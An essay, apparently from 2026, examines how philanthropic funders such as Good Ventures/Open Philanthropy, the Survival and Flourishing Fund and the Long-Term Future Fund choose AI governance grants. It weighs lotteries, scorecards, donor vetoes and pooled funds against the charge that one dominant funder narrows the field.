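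A lottery can correct for a funder's taste in projects but not for how the funder defines the field, because that definition can be built into the standard for entering the draw. If the standard covers only whether the applicant is competent and the plan makes sense, a heterodox proposal can enter. If the work must also be relevant to transformative AI, a critic who rejects that focus is excluded before the draw.

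Lotteries also let a funder measure what its grants achieved, because winners and losers differ only by luck. If 40 scholars of AI governance entered a draw for 20 fellowships, the funder could check five years later how many in each group still worked in the field and on which questions. This would show directly, at least for marginal applicants, what people would have done without the money, which defenders and critics of Good Ventures mostly have to guess.

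A more radical alternative is to give every qualified researcher a small, steady income. Sakamoto's *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution than Baseline Funding* extended Avin's model to compare this baseline funding with lotteries. Baseline funding could encourage long-term work because researchers can count on it, but each gets much less than a lottery winner would. With $10 million a year, a funder could give $50,000 each to 200 scholars or $500,000 each to 20 lottery winners. The smaller sum will not pay for a research center, but it would let a scholar pursue a question that no officer, panel or donor likes without having to please anyone at renewal.

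### What carries over to AI governance

These experiments mostly measured novelty or scientific output, while the narrowing charge concerns disagreement. A proposal to combine export controls on computer chips with the law of maritime insurance would be very novel by the keyword measure, though its author might accept everything the main funder believes. A proposal to study how hiring software treats older applicants would look familiar because many people have written about discrimination in hiring, even though its author rejects the funder's question. A funder could therefore score highly on novelty without supporting anyone who disagrees with it.

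A medical reviewer who gives a strange proposal a low score usually doubts that it will work, while a reviewer in AI governance may fear the harm it would do if it succeeded. Better calibration, independent scoring and tolerance of failure can help with doubts about whether an idea will work, but they do much less to address opposition to its purpose.

Governance research also has no agreed measure of success, whereas medicine at least has citations and patents, imperfect as they are. In governance, papers on whatever subject the funder had already made popular would tend to get more citations. Suppose 90 researchers work on transformative AI and ten on present harms, and each cites only work on her own subject. A paper on transformative AI could be cited by up to 90 of them, but a paper on present harms could be cited by at most ten, even if it were better. Judged by its number of highly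 cited papers, the subject the funder backed would seem more successful. Counting laws and policies would avoid this problem, but people disagree about whether a given law did any good.

Finding reviewers would also be harder in AI governance. Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 accomplished researchers from a single university, two-thirds of whom had never published on the disease in question. In a small field with one dominant funder, many of the people qualified to sit on a panel have received money from the funder or hope to. Their scores would not be independent of the funder's views, or of each other's, so a committee might add less to one officer's judgment than the medical studies imply. The funder could recruit reviewers from law, economics or the study of other technologies. They would know less about AI but, judging by the medical experiment, they might also score proposals more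 generously.

The largest difference is that ARPA-E's directors ran a bold program within a public funding system that mostly uses peer review, so an inventor they turned down could try agencies that chose projects differently. None of these studies covers a field where a single bold funder supplies most of the money. ARPA-E's good results are therefore a poor guide to what happens to projects that such a funder's officers fail to appreciate.

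## How funders of AI governance work have decided in practice

In 2016 Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy to enter controversies and to back projects that most outsiders found strange. Good Ventures tested that expectation in 2024, when it stopped funding several kinds of unusual work. Other funders have tried different ways of deciding what to fund. Some have funded projects that another funder refused, which allows a rough comparison.

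### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas within its existing causes and, by default, take on no new causes in the near term. The areas made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants and less than 10 percent of any one program. Oliver Habryka estimated that it gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, which would put the cuts below $30 million a year. Good Ventures said that it had expanded too fast, that each new area took up its leaders' time and energy, and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies in which they felt "more bought in". It added that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision was not a judgment on the grantees' work.

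The announcement did not list the areas. People who followed the cuts mentioned wild animal and invertebrate welfare. Alexander Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy, gave the possible moral status of digital minds as an example of a new area that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. None of these areas is AI governance in the usual sense, but how the donor decided is relevant to any unusual agenda.

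Moskovitz explained online that he thought the areas were valuable in expectation, but that grants also drew on his energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence, which he had less of to spare than money. He thought people were wrong to reduce this to a fear of bad publicity, although one of his examples was about blame. In 2019 he and Tuna had funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's district attorney, in work unrelated to the grant. Many people in the city held it against them, though Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin. He had once suggested giving money to intermediaries who would make their own decisions, but his team convinced him that critics would hold him responsible anyway.

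Under hits-based giving, a funder compares the expected good of a grant with its price. Moskovitz in effect added a personal burden that is no smaller for small grants. Suppose a donor would pay $200,000 to avoid the worry and explanation that a controversial grant brings. Counting that amount, a $5 million grant costs him 4 percent more, while a $100,000 grant to one unconventional scholar costs three times as much. Such a donor will tend to drop small grants for heterodox work first, even if he thinks they are good bets.

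This is an understandable way to feel about one's own money, and it need not involve hostility to dissent. But it counts against the claim that one person with authority tolerates unusual agendas better than a committee does. A well-known donor gets nearly all the blame for a strange grant, while committee members can share it.

Good Ventures later relaxed some of its limits. At the start of October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that the foundation was open to work on digital minds and would consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and some research on the long-run future. A single donor can reopen a field by changing his mind, which is an advantage over a committee. But by then people in these areas had spent more than a year looking for money elsewhere, and the reopening was only partial. Coefficient Giving's call for more funders, published the day after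 that report, still gave some conservative groups as an example of work that might not suit Good Ventures.

### The exchange of November 2024

A few months after the cuts, lukeprog wrote that Good Ventures was among the most open and flexible of the AI funders his team advised. He was in a good position to know, though outsiders can't check his claim. But openness matters more in a large donor than in a small one. A foundation that gives $600 million a year and rules out 5 percent of good projects leaves a gap of about $30 million, while one that gives $2 million and rules out 90 percent leaves a gap of less than $2 million. Good Ventures could therefore be the most open donor in the field and still leave its largest gap.

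lukeprog also argued that other donors could pick up what Good Ventures declined. In the previous year his team had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them to organizations working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had recently left. He acknowledged that these donors declined most of his team's recommendations, but said that the recommendations often got the organizations funded all the same. Habryka drew a gloomier conclusion from the refusals. If the other donors turned down most of what they saw, he thought, a group that Good Ventures wouldn't support had lost much of its chance of funding.

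They could both be right. Suppose Open Philanthropy recommends a project to five donors who decide independently and each accept 20 percent of the recommendations they see. Each donor declines most recommendations, but the project has a 67 percent chance of getting some funding. That is much lower than the near certainty of funding after a recommendation to Good Ventures, and the project may get only part of its budget. If the five donors have similar tastes, its chances are lower than 67 percent.

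Habryka claimed that Good Ventures supplied about 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Lukeprog denied this and linked to a joint project with other donors as a counterexample. The figure depended partly on how to assign credit for such projects. Habryka estimated that the other donors were contributing $20 million a year to this one and gave Open Philanthropy credit for half. At $10 million each, he calculated, Open Philanthropy would need about three such projects a year to bring Good Ventures' share below 95 percent. He left out gifts that donors would have made without any advice, which is sensible for measuring influence. But the calculation covers all of Open Philanthropy's causes, not AI governance in particular.

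lukeprog confirmed Good Ventures' reluctance to fund right-of-center advocacy only when asked. In his first post he said only that his team recommended such work to "several funders". Jason, who thought such a central donor owed the field openness about what it won't fund, asked why that sentence left out Good Ventures. Another participant, David Mathers, asked which kinds of advocacy lukeprog meant and got no answer in the thread.

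Moskovitz had already said that he had decided to explain less because, in his experience, people used every detail he offered for another attack. Saying less protects the donor, but it can lead applicants to waste time on proposals the donor has privately ruled out. If 50 groups each spend 20 hours on such proposals, they waste 1,000 hours. A short public list of exclusions would save most of that time without requiring the donor to defend each item.

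### A free officer and a donor's veto

Individual judgment seems to have mattered a good deal at Open Philanthropy. According to lukeprog, even the staff who worked on AI often disagreed about which grants were good enough, and they had never decided by majority vote. If so, an officer who was unusually enthusiastic about a grant did not have to persuade most of her colleagues.

But she still needed a willing donor, because letting a few people decide protects unusual work only if those people are willing to pay for it. Suppose an officer has a 60 percent chance of seeing the merit in an odd project, but the donor has ruled out that kind of work. The project then has no chance of getting the donor's money. Three independent reviewers, each with a 10 percent chance of approving it, would fund it 2.8 percent of the time by majority vote.

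The veto also reverses Karnofsky's reasoning that the person closest to the work should have the most say. Good Ventures stopped funding the areas partly because its leaders lacked the time to engage with them, so the people with the least time for the details made the final decision. Moskovitz said he had first tried to be more selective, but could not connect his first impressions of grants well enough with how they turned out. By then he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to leave the decisions to its staff, so he excluded broader categories of grants.

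These broad exclusions affect what staff do before a grant reaches the donor. Berger said that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant that might use up Good Ventures' limited attention. Habryka expected staff estimates to become less accurate wherever the donor had strong feelings about reputation, because staff have to stay on good terms with their main donor and repeated disagreement is tiring. He gave no example of a distorted estimate, but if he is right, officers will sincerely come to think less of the projects their donor dislikes without anyone noticing a veto.

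A fund's host can limit it in a similar way. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants from 2017, worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Caleb Parikh, who ran it, announced in August 2026 that it would close. One reason he gave in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* was that some grants created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the fund's host. Many of the grants he was most excited about went to individuals or companies, or were close to policy advocacy, and they took a disproportionate amount of time. He found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider" around what the host could handle. He thought the host's caution was reasonable but did not want to work under it.

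### Should funders keep a scorecard?

In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had run out of money, published a detailed complaint about how funders choose AI governance grants. Five funders had turned him down: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview. He had an obvious grievance, but he reproduced rejection letters for readers to judge and sent the funders a draft so they could correct his facts.

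He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services on the Pacific coast. Applicants knew in advance how many points each criterion was worth. A rehousing program could get up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever was hard to measure, and the organizers averaged their scores and published the results.

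Open Philanthropy, by contrast, wrote to him that it admired his group's policy thinking but doubted its political skills. It said the group did not meet its "especially high bar" for advocacy organizations, but did not give a score or define that bar. Open Philanthropy publishes six criteria for governance grants: the applicant's theory of how the work will help, track record, strategic judgment, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. He could connect the letter to at most three of them. Longview told him only that it had found more promising opportunities.

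He also looked up the five funders' AI grantmakers on LinkedIn and in their official biographies. He found none who had made grants outside organizations connected with effective altruism, and only six who had worked for ordinary charities in any role. Public profiles can be incomplete, and he left out people who work on other causes, including one at Longview who had spent ten years running nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation. He estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate, and suspected that grantmakers who had mostly been researchers found research easier to appreciate.

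Defenders of hits-based giving can reply that a scorecard favors what the funder already knows how to look for. Suppose a funder scores projects from 0 to 5 on each of Open Philanthropy's six criteria. A solid project gets 4 on each, for a total of 24. A bold project by a newcomer gets 5 for its theory, strategic judgment and cost-effectiveness, but only 1 for track record, 2 for awareness of risks and 3 for scale, for a total of 21. Doubling the weight of the newcomer's three strongest criteria would only produce a tie, at 36 points each.

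But he thought funders should be free to overrule the total, provided they wrote down why. An officer could still choose the newcomer, and her colleagues would know that she had set aside the weak track record. Directors at ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, use reviewers' scores in a similar way, and it seems a bold funder would lose only some time by doing so.

One grantmaker raised a different objection, that groups would chase points, for example by arranging hundreds of useless meetings in Congress. The proponent of the points system answered that a funder could score the quality of meetings too. That would help, but it would bring back much of the personal judgment he wanted to constrain. The deeper problem is that nobody knows what the points should measure, since the catastrophes that a paper on licensing prevented can't be counted like apartments. A manager at the Long-Term Future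 Fund had once proposed comparing projects by how many millionths of a catastrophe they would avert per dollar, but later gave up because this was too hard to estimate.

Funders who rely on informal judgment tend to favor friends, familiar kinds of work and applicants who interview well, and they leave no record that would reveal the bias. A scorecard favors established groups and measurable results. Any mistake in it affects every application, though critics can at least find the mistake and dispute it. A scorecard can narrow a field more than informal judgment if one dominant funder uses it for every applicant, because those who fit the criteria badly have nowhere else to apply.

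### One enthusiast or an average

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began with Jaan Tallinn's money, gives unusual projects more protection than most procedures do. As described in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's “S-process” for making grant recommendations* and by people who have taken part, a round works roughly like this:

1. The donors agree on six people, called recommenders, who read the applications and declare conflicts of interest.
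2. For each application, a recommender estimates the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how quickly the value falls in between.
3. The recommenders meet several times to discuss their disagreements and revise their estimates.
4. The donors decide how much money to entrust to each recommender.
5. A computer program lets the recommenders take turns. On each turn, one of them assigns $1,000 to whichever application he or she now values most.
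6. The donors decide whether to follow the result.

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one enthusiastic recommender can get a grant funded because other recommenders' doubts don't count against it. They may persuade her to change her mind in a meeting, but they can't outvote her. The fund's 2026 round has a main track and two specialized ones, Freedom and Fairness. All three consider every eligible application to the main round, which gives an unusual proposal more chances to find a strong supporter.

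A recommender in an earlier round, which distributed $9.6 million, thought the process rewarded applicants for asking for too much. Suppose he values the first dollar to a project at 10 units, and the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. If his next-best use of the money is worth 5 units per dollar, the project gets $100,000. If its leaders persuade him that they could use $400,000, it gets $200,000, even though he thinks no better of their work.

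He also found that the recommenders had more money than good places to give it, so applicants didn't need to excite anyone as long as they seemed competent, fitted a familiar story about impact and alarmed no one. Six people each had the power to approve grants, but they chose largely similar recipients. Most of the money went to organizations that openly identified with effective altruism, although the fund had no formal connection to the movement.

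The Long-Term Future Fund averaged its managers' opinions. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and others could add their scores. The fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for years and later rose to 2.9. A proposal that scored 5, 1 and 1 would average 2.3, enough at the lowest threshold but not at the highest, while three scores of 3 would pass at any of them. At 2.9, a proposal with three scores, one of them a 5, would need the other two to average at least 1.85. If nobody else voted, the investigator could decide alone.

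The fund's managers were mostly part-time. Parikh wrote that the fund relied on people who spent most of their working lives doing the kind of work it funded, because full-time grantmakers seldom develop deep views of their own. This reasonably answers the complaint about inexperienced grantmakers, but such part-time managers are also more likely to know the applicants.

Open Philanthropy has also helped the US National Science Foundation (NSF) pay for research on the safety of machine learning systems. The NSF used its ordinary peer review, in which outside scientists rate the proposals and a program officer recommends which to fund. That research was technical, but a donor could fund governance research the same way. The donor would still help choose the subject, and reviewers it had not appointed would mostly decide who received the money.

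| Procedure | What gets a grant through | What can stop it | Probable bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy with Good Ventures | An officer's case that senior staff accept | Senior staff or the donor | Against whatever the donor dislikes |
| Scorecard | A high total | Weakness on several criteria | Toward measurable results and long records |
| Long-Term Future Fund | A high average score | Lukewarm voters | Toward proposals nobody minds |
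| Survival and Flourishing Fund | One keen recommender | Lack of a keen recommender, or the donors | Toward people the recommenders know |
| National Science Foundation | Good ratings from outside reviewers | Poor ratings or the program officer | Toward familiar methods |

### When one funder paid for what another refused

These differences matter only if funders reach different decisions, and in a few cases they did. Longview set up a fund for research on digital sentience, close to the area that Good Ventures had declined to fund. A commenter on *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* expected the fund to pay for assorted studies with little bearing on averting an AI takeover, though he said he held this view weakly. The case for having several funders can still be good even if he was right, because researchers who disagreed with him had somewhere to apply.

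The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, an independent fund, covered some technical safety work while Open Philanthropy lagged, as Coefficient Giving acknowledged. It pools several donors' money to act fast. Nobody had objected to the work, but the larger funder was late, and having a second decision-maker limited the damage.

Moskovitz now appears more willing to fund Habryka's grantmaking projects than his adviser, Open Philanthropy, once was. Habryka had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a related project, Lightspeed Grants, partly to bring more donors into the field. He said Open Philanthropy had declined to pay for this work and discouraged him from doing it, though he admitted that it was not crazy to leave the cost to Tallinn. In 2026 he started Lightcone Commons, which uses the same process. *Lightcone Commons* lists Moskovitz for about $5 million in the first round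 and $10 million over the first year if that round goes well.

In a case on the other side, five funders with quite different procedures all refused to fund the Center for AI Policy. The Center may have been a weak applicant. If five independent funders each had a 30 percent chance of approving it, all five would still refuse about 17 percent of the time. But the refusals were not entirely independent. A recommender at the Survival and Flourishing Fund told the Center that he had mainly deferred to people in Washington, and a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had previously worked for the Center and thought political advocacy unpromising. In a small field, even funders with different procedures hear about an applicant from the same few people.

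### More donors or more deciders?

By late 2026, applicants in AI governance had several new places to apply for funding but had lost some old ones, including the Long-Term Future Fund. Longview was also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. The Transformative AI Fund, which opened on August 11 according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026), started with about $1 million and has taken over much of the Long-Term Future Fund's role.

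Its head, Lowe Lundin, makes an explicitly hits-based case for small early grants, typically under $150,000, and accepts that most will achieve little. Anyone can apply at any time, because he expects many of the best projects to be ones he would not have thought to request. He has also promised quarterly reports with examples of what the fund supported and why. One person still makes the decisions, but open applications and a commitment to explain some of them answer part of the complaint about informal grantmaking without using a scorecard. Large projects will still need other funders, since he expects grants above $300,000 to be rare.

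Lightcone Commons has evaluators, rather than donors, rank the projects. Each donor chooses which evaluators to follow and in what proportion. According to *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, donors can also bring their own evaluators or fund a project directly. The provisional list for the first round totals about $24 million, including $10 million (41 percent) from Tallinn and $5 million (21 percent) from Moskovitz.

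The number of independent opinions this adds depends on whom the donors follow. Suppose Tallinn entrusts 60 percent of his $10 million to one evaluator and Moskovitz entrusts half of his $5 million to the same person. She then directs $8.5 million of their $15 million, or 57 percent. If they chose different evaluators, neither would direct more than $6 million. Publishing these proportions after each round would be useful, because you can't tell from a list of donors how concentrated the decisions are.

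Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has gone further toward pooling donors' money. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, its head described a major change of direction as Good Ventures neared its intended level of spending (Berger 2025). The organization had just launched a fund of more than $100 million against lead poisoning, its first large venture with other donors, according to the report's email edition. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* counts 13 funds since the renaming, each for one cause and open to several donors. One of them, Navigating Transformative AI, issued the call for governance proposals that closed in January 2026.

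Coefficient Giving now pools other donors' money, whereas a month before its renaming it mostly advised them on their own giving. An advised donor sees only the projects that staff bring her, but she can refuse them, and lukeprog's donors refused most of them. A donor who pays into a pool leaves that decision to the staff. The pool may be larger and steadier than Good Ventures' money alone, but it adds nobody who might notice a project the staff have overlooked.

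Pooling could still weaken Good Ventures' veto. Suppose a pool has $70 million from Good Ventures and $30 million from other donors, and an officer wants to give $500,000 to a group that Good Ventures won't support. If she can charge the grant to the other donors' share, the group gets funded. If Good Ventures' restrictions apply to the whole pool, the veto covers an extra $30 million, and the group would have been better off had the other donors given separately. Donors have reason to ask which rule applies before joining such a fund.

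Habryka doubted that new donors could escape Moskovitz's influence inside the same organization. He thought that if a donor arrived with more than about $200 million, some staff should leave and set up a separate adviser, because those who stayed would always have Moskovitz's reputation in mind. Another participant in the discussion was more hopeful, and pointed out that many think tanks began with one donor and gradually built their own reputations. Moskovitz said that, as far as he knew, he did not interfere with Open Philanthropy's other donors. He also said he would happily give up his board seat. He thought he had so much power only because nobody else was paying for the unusual work.
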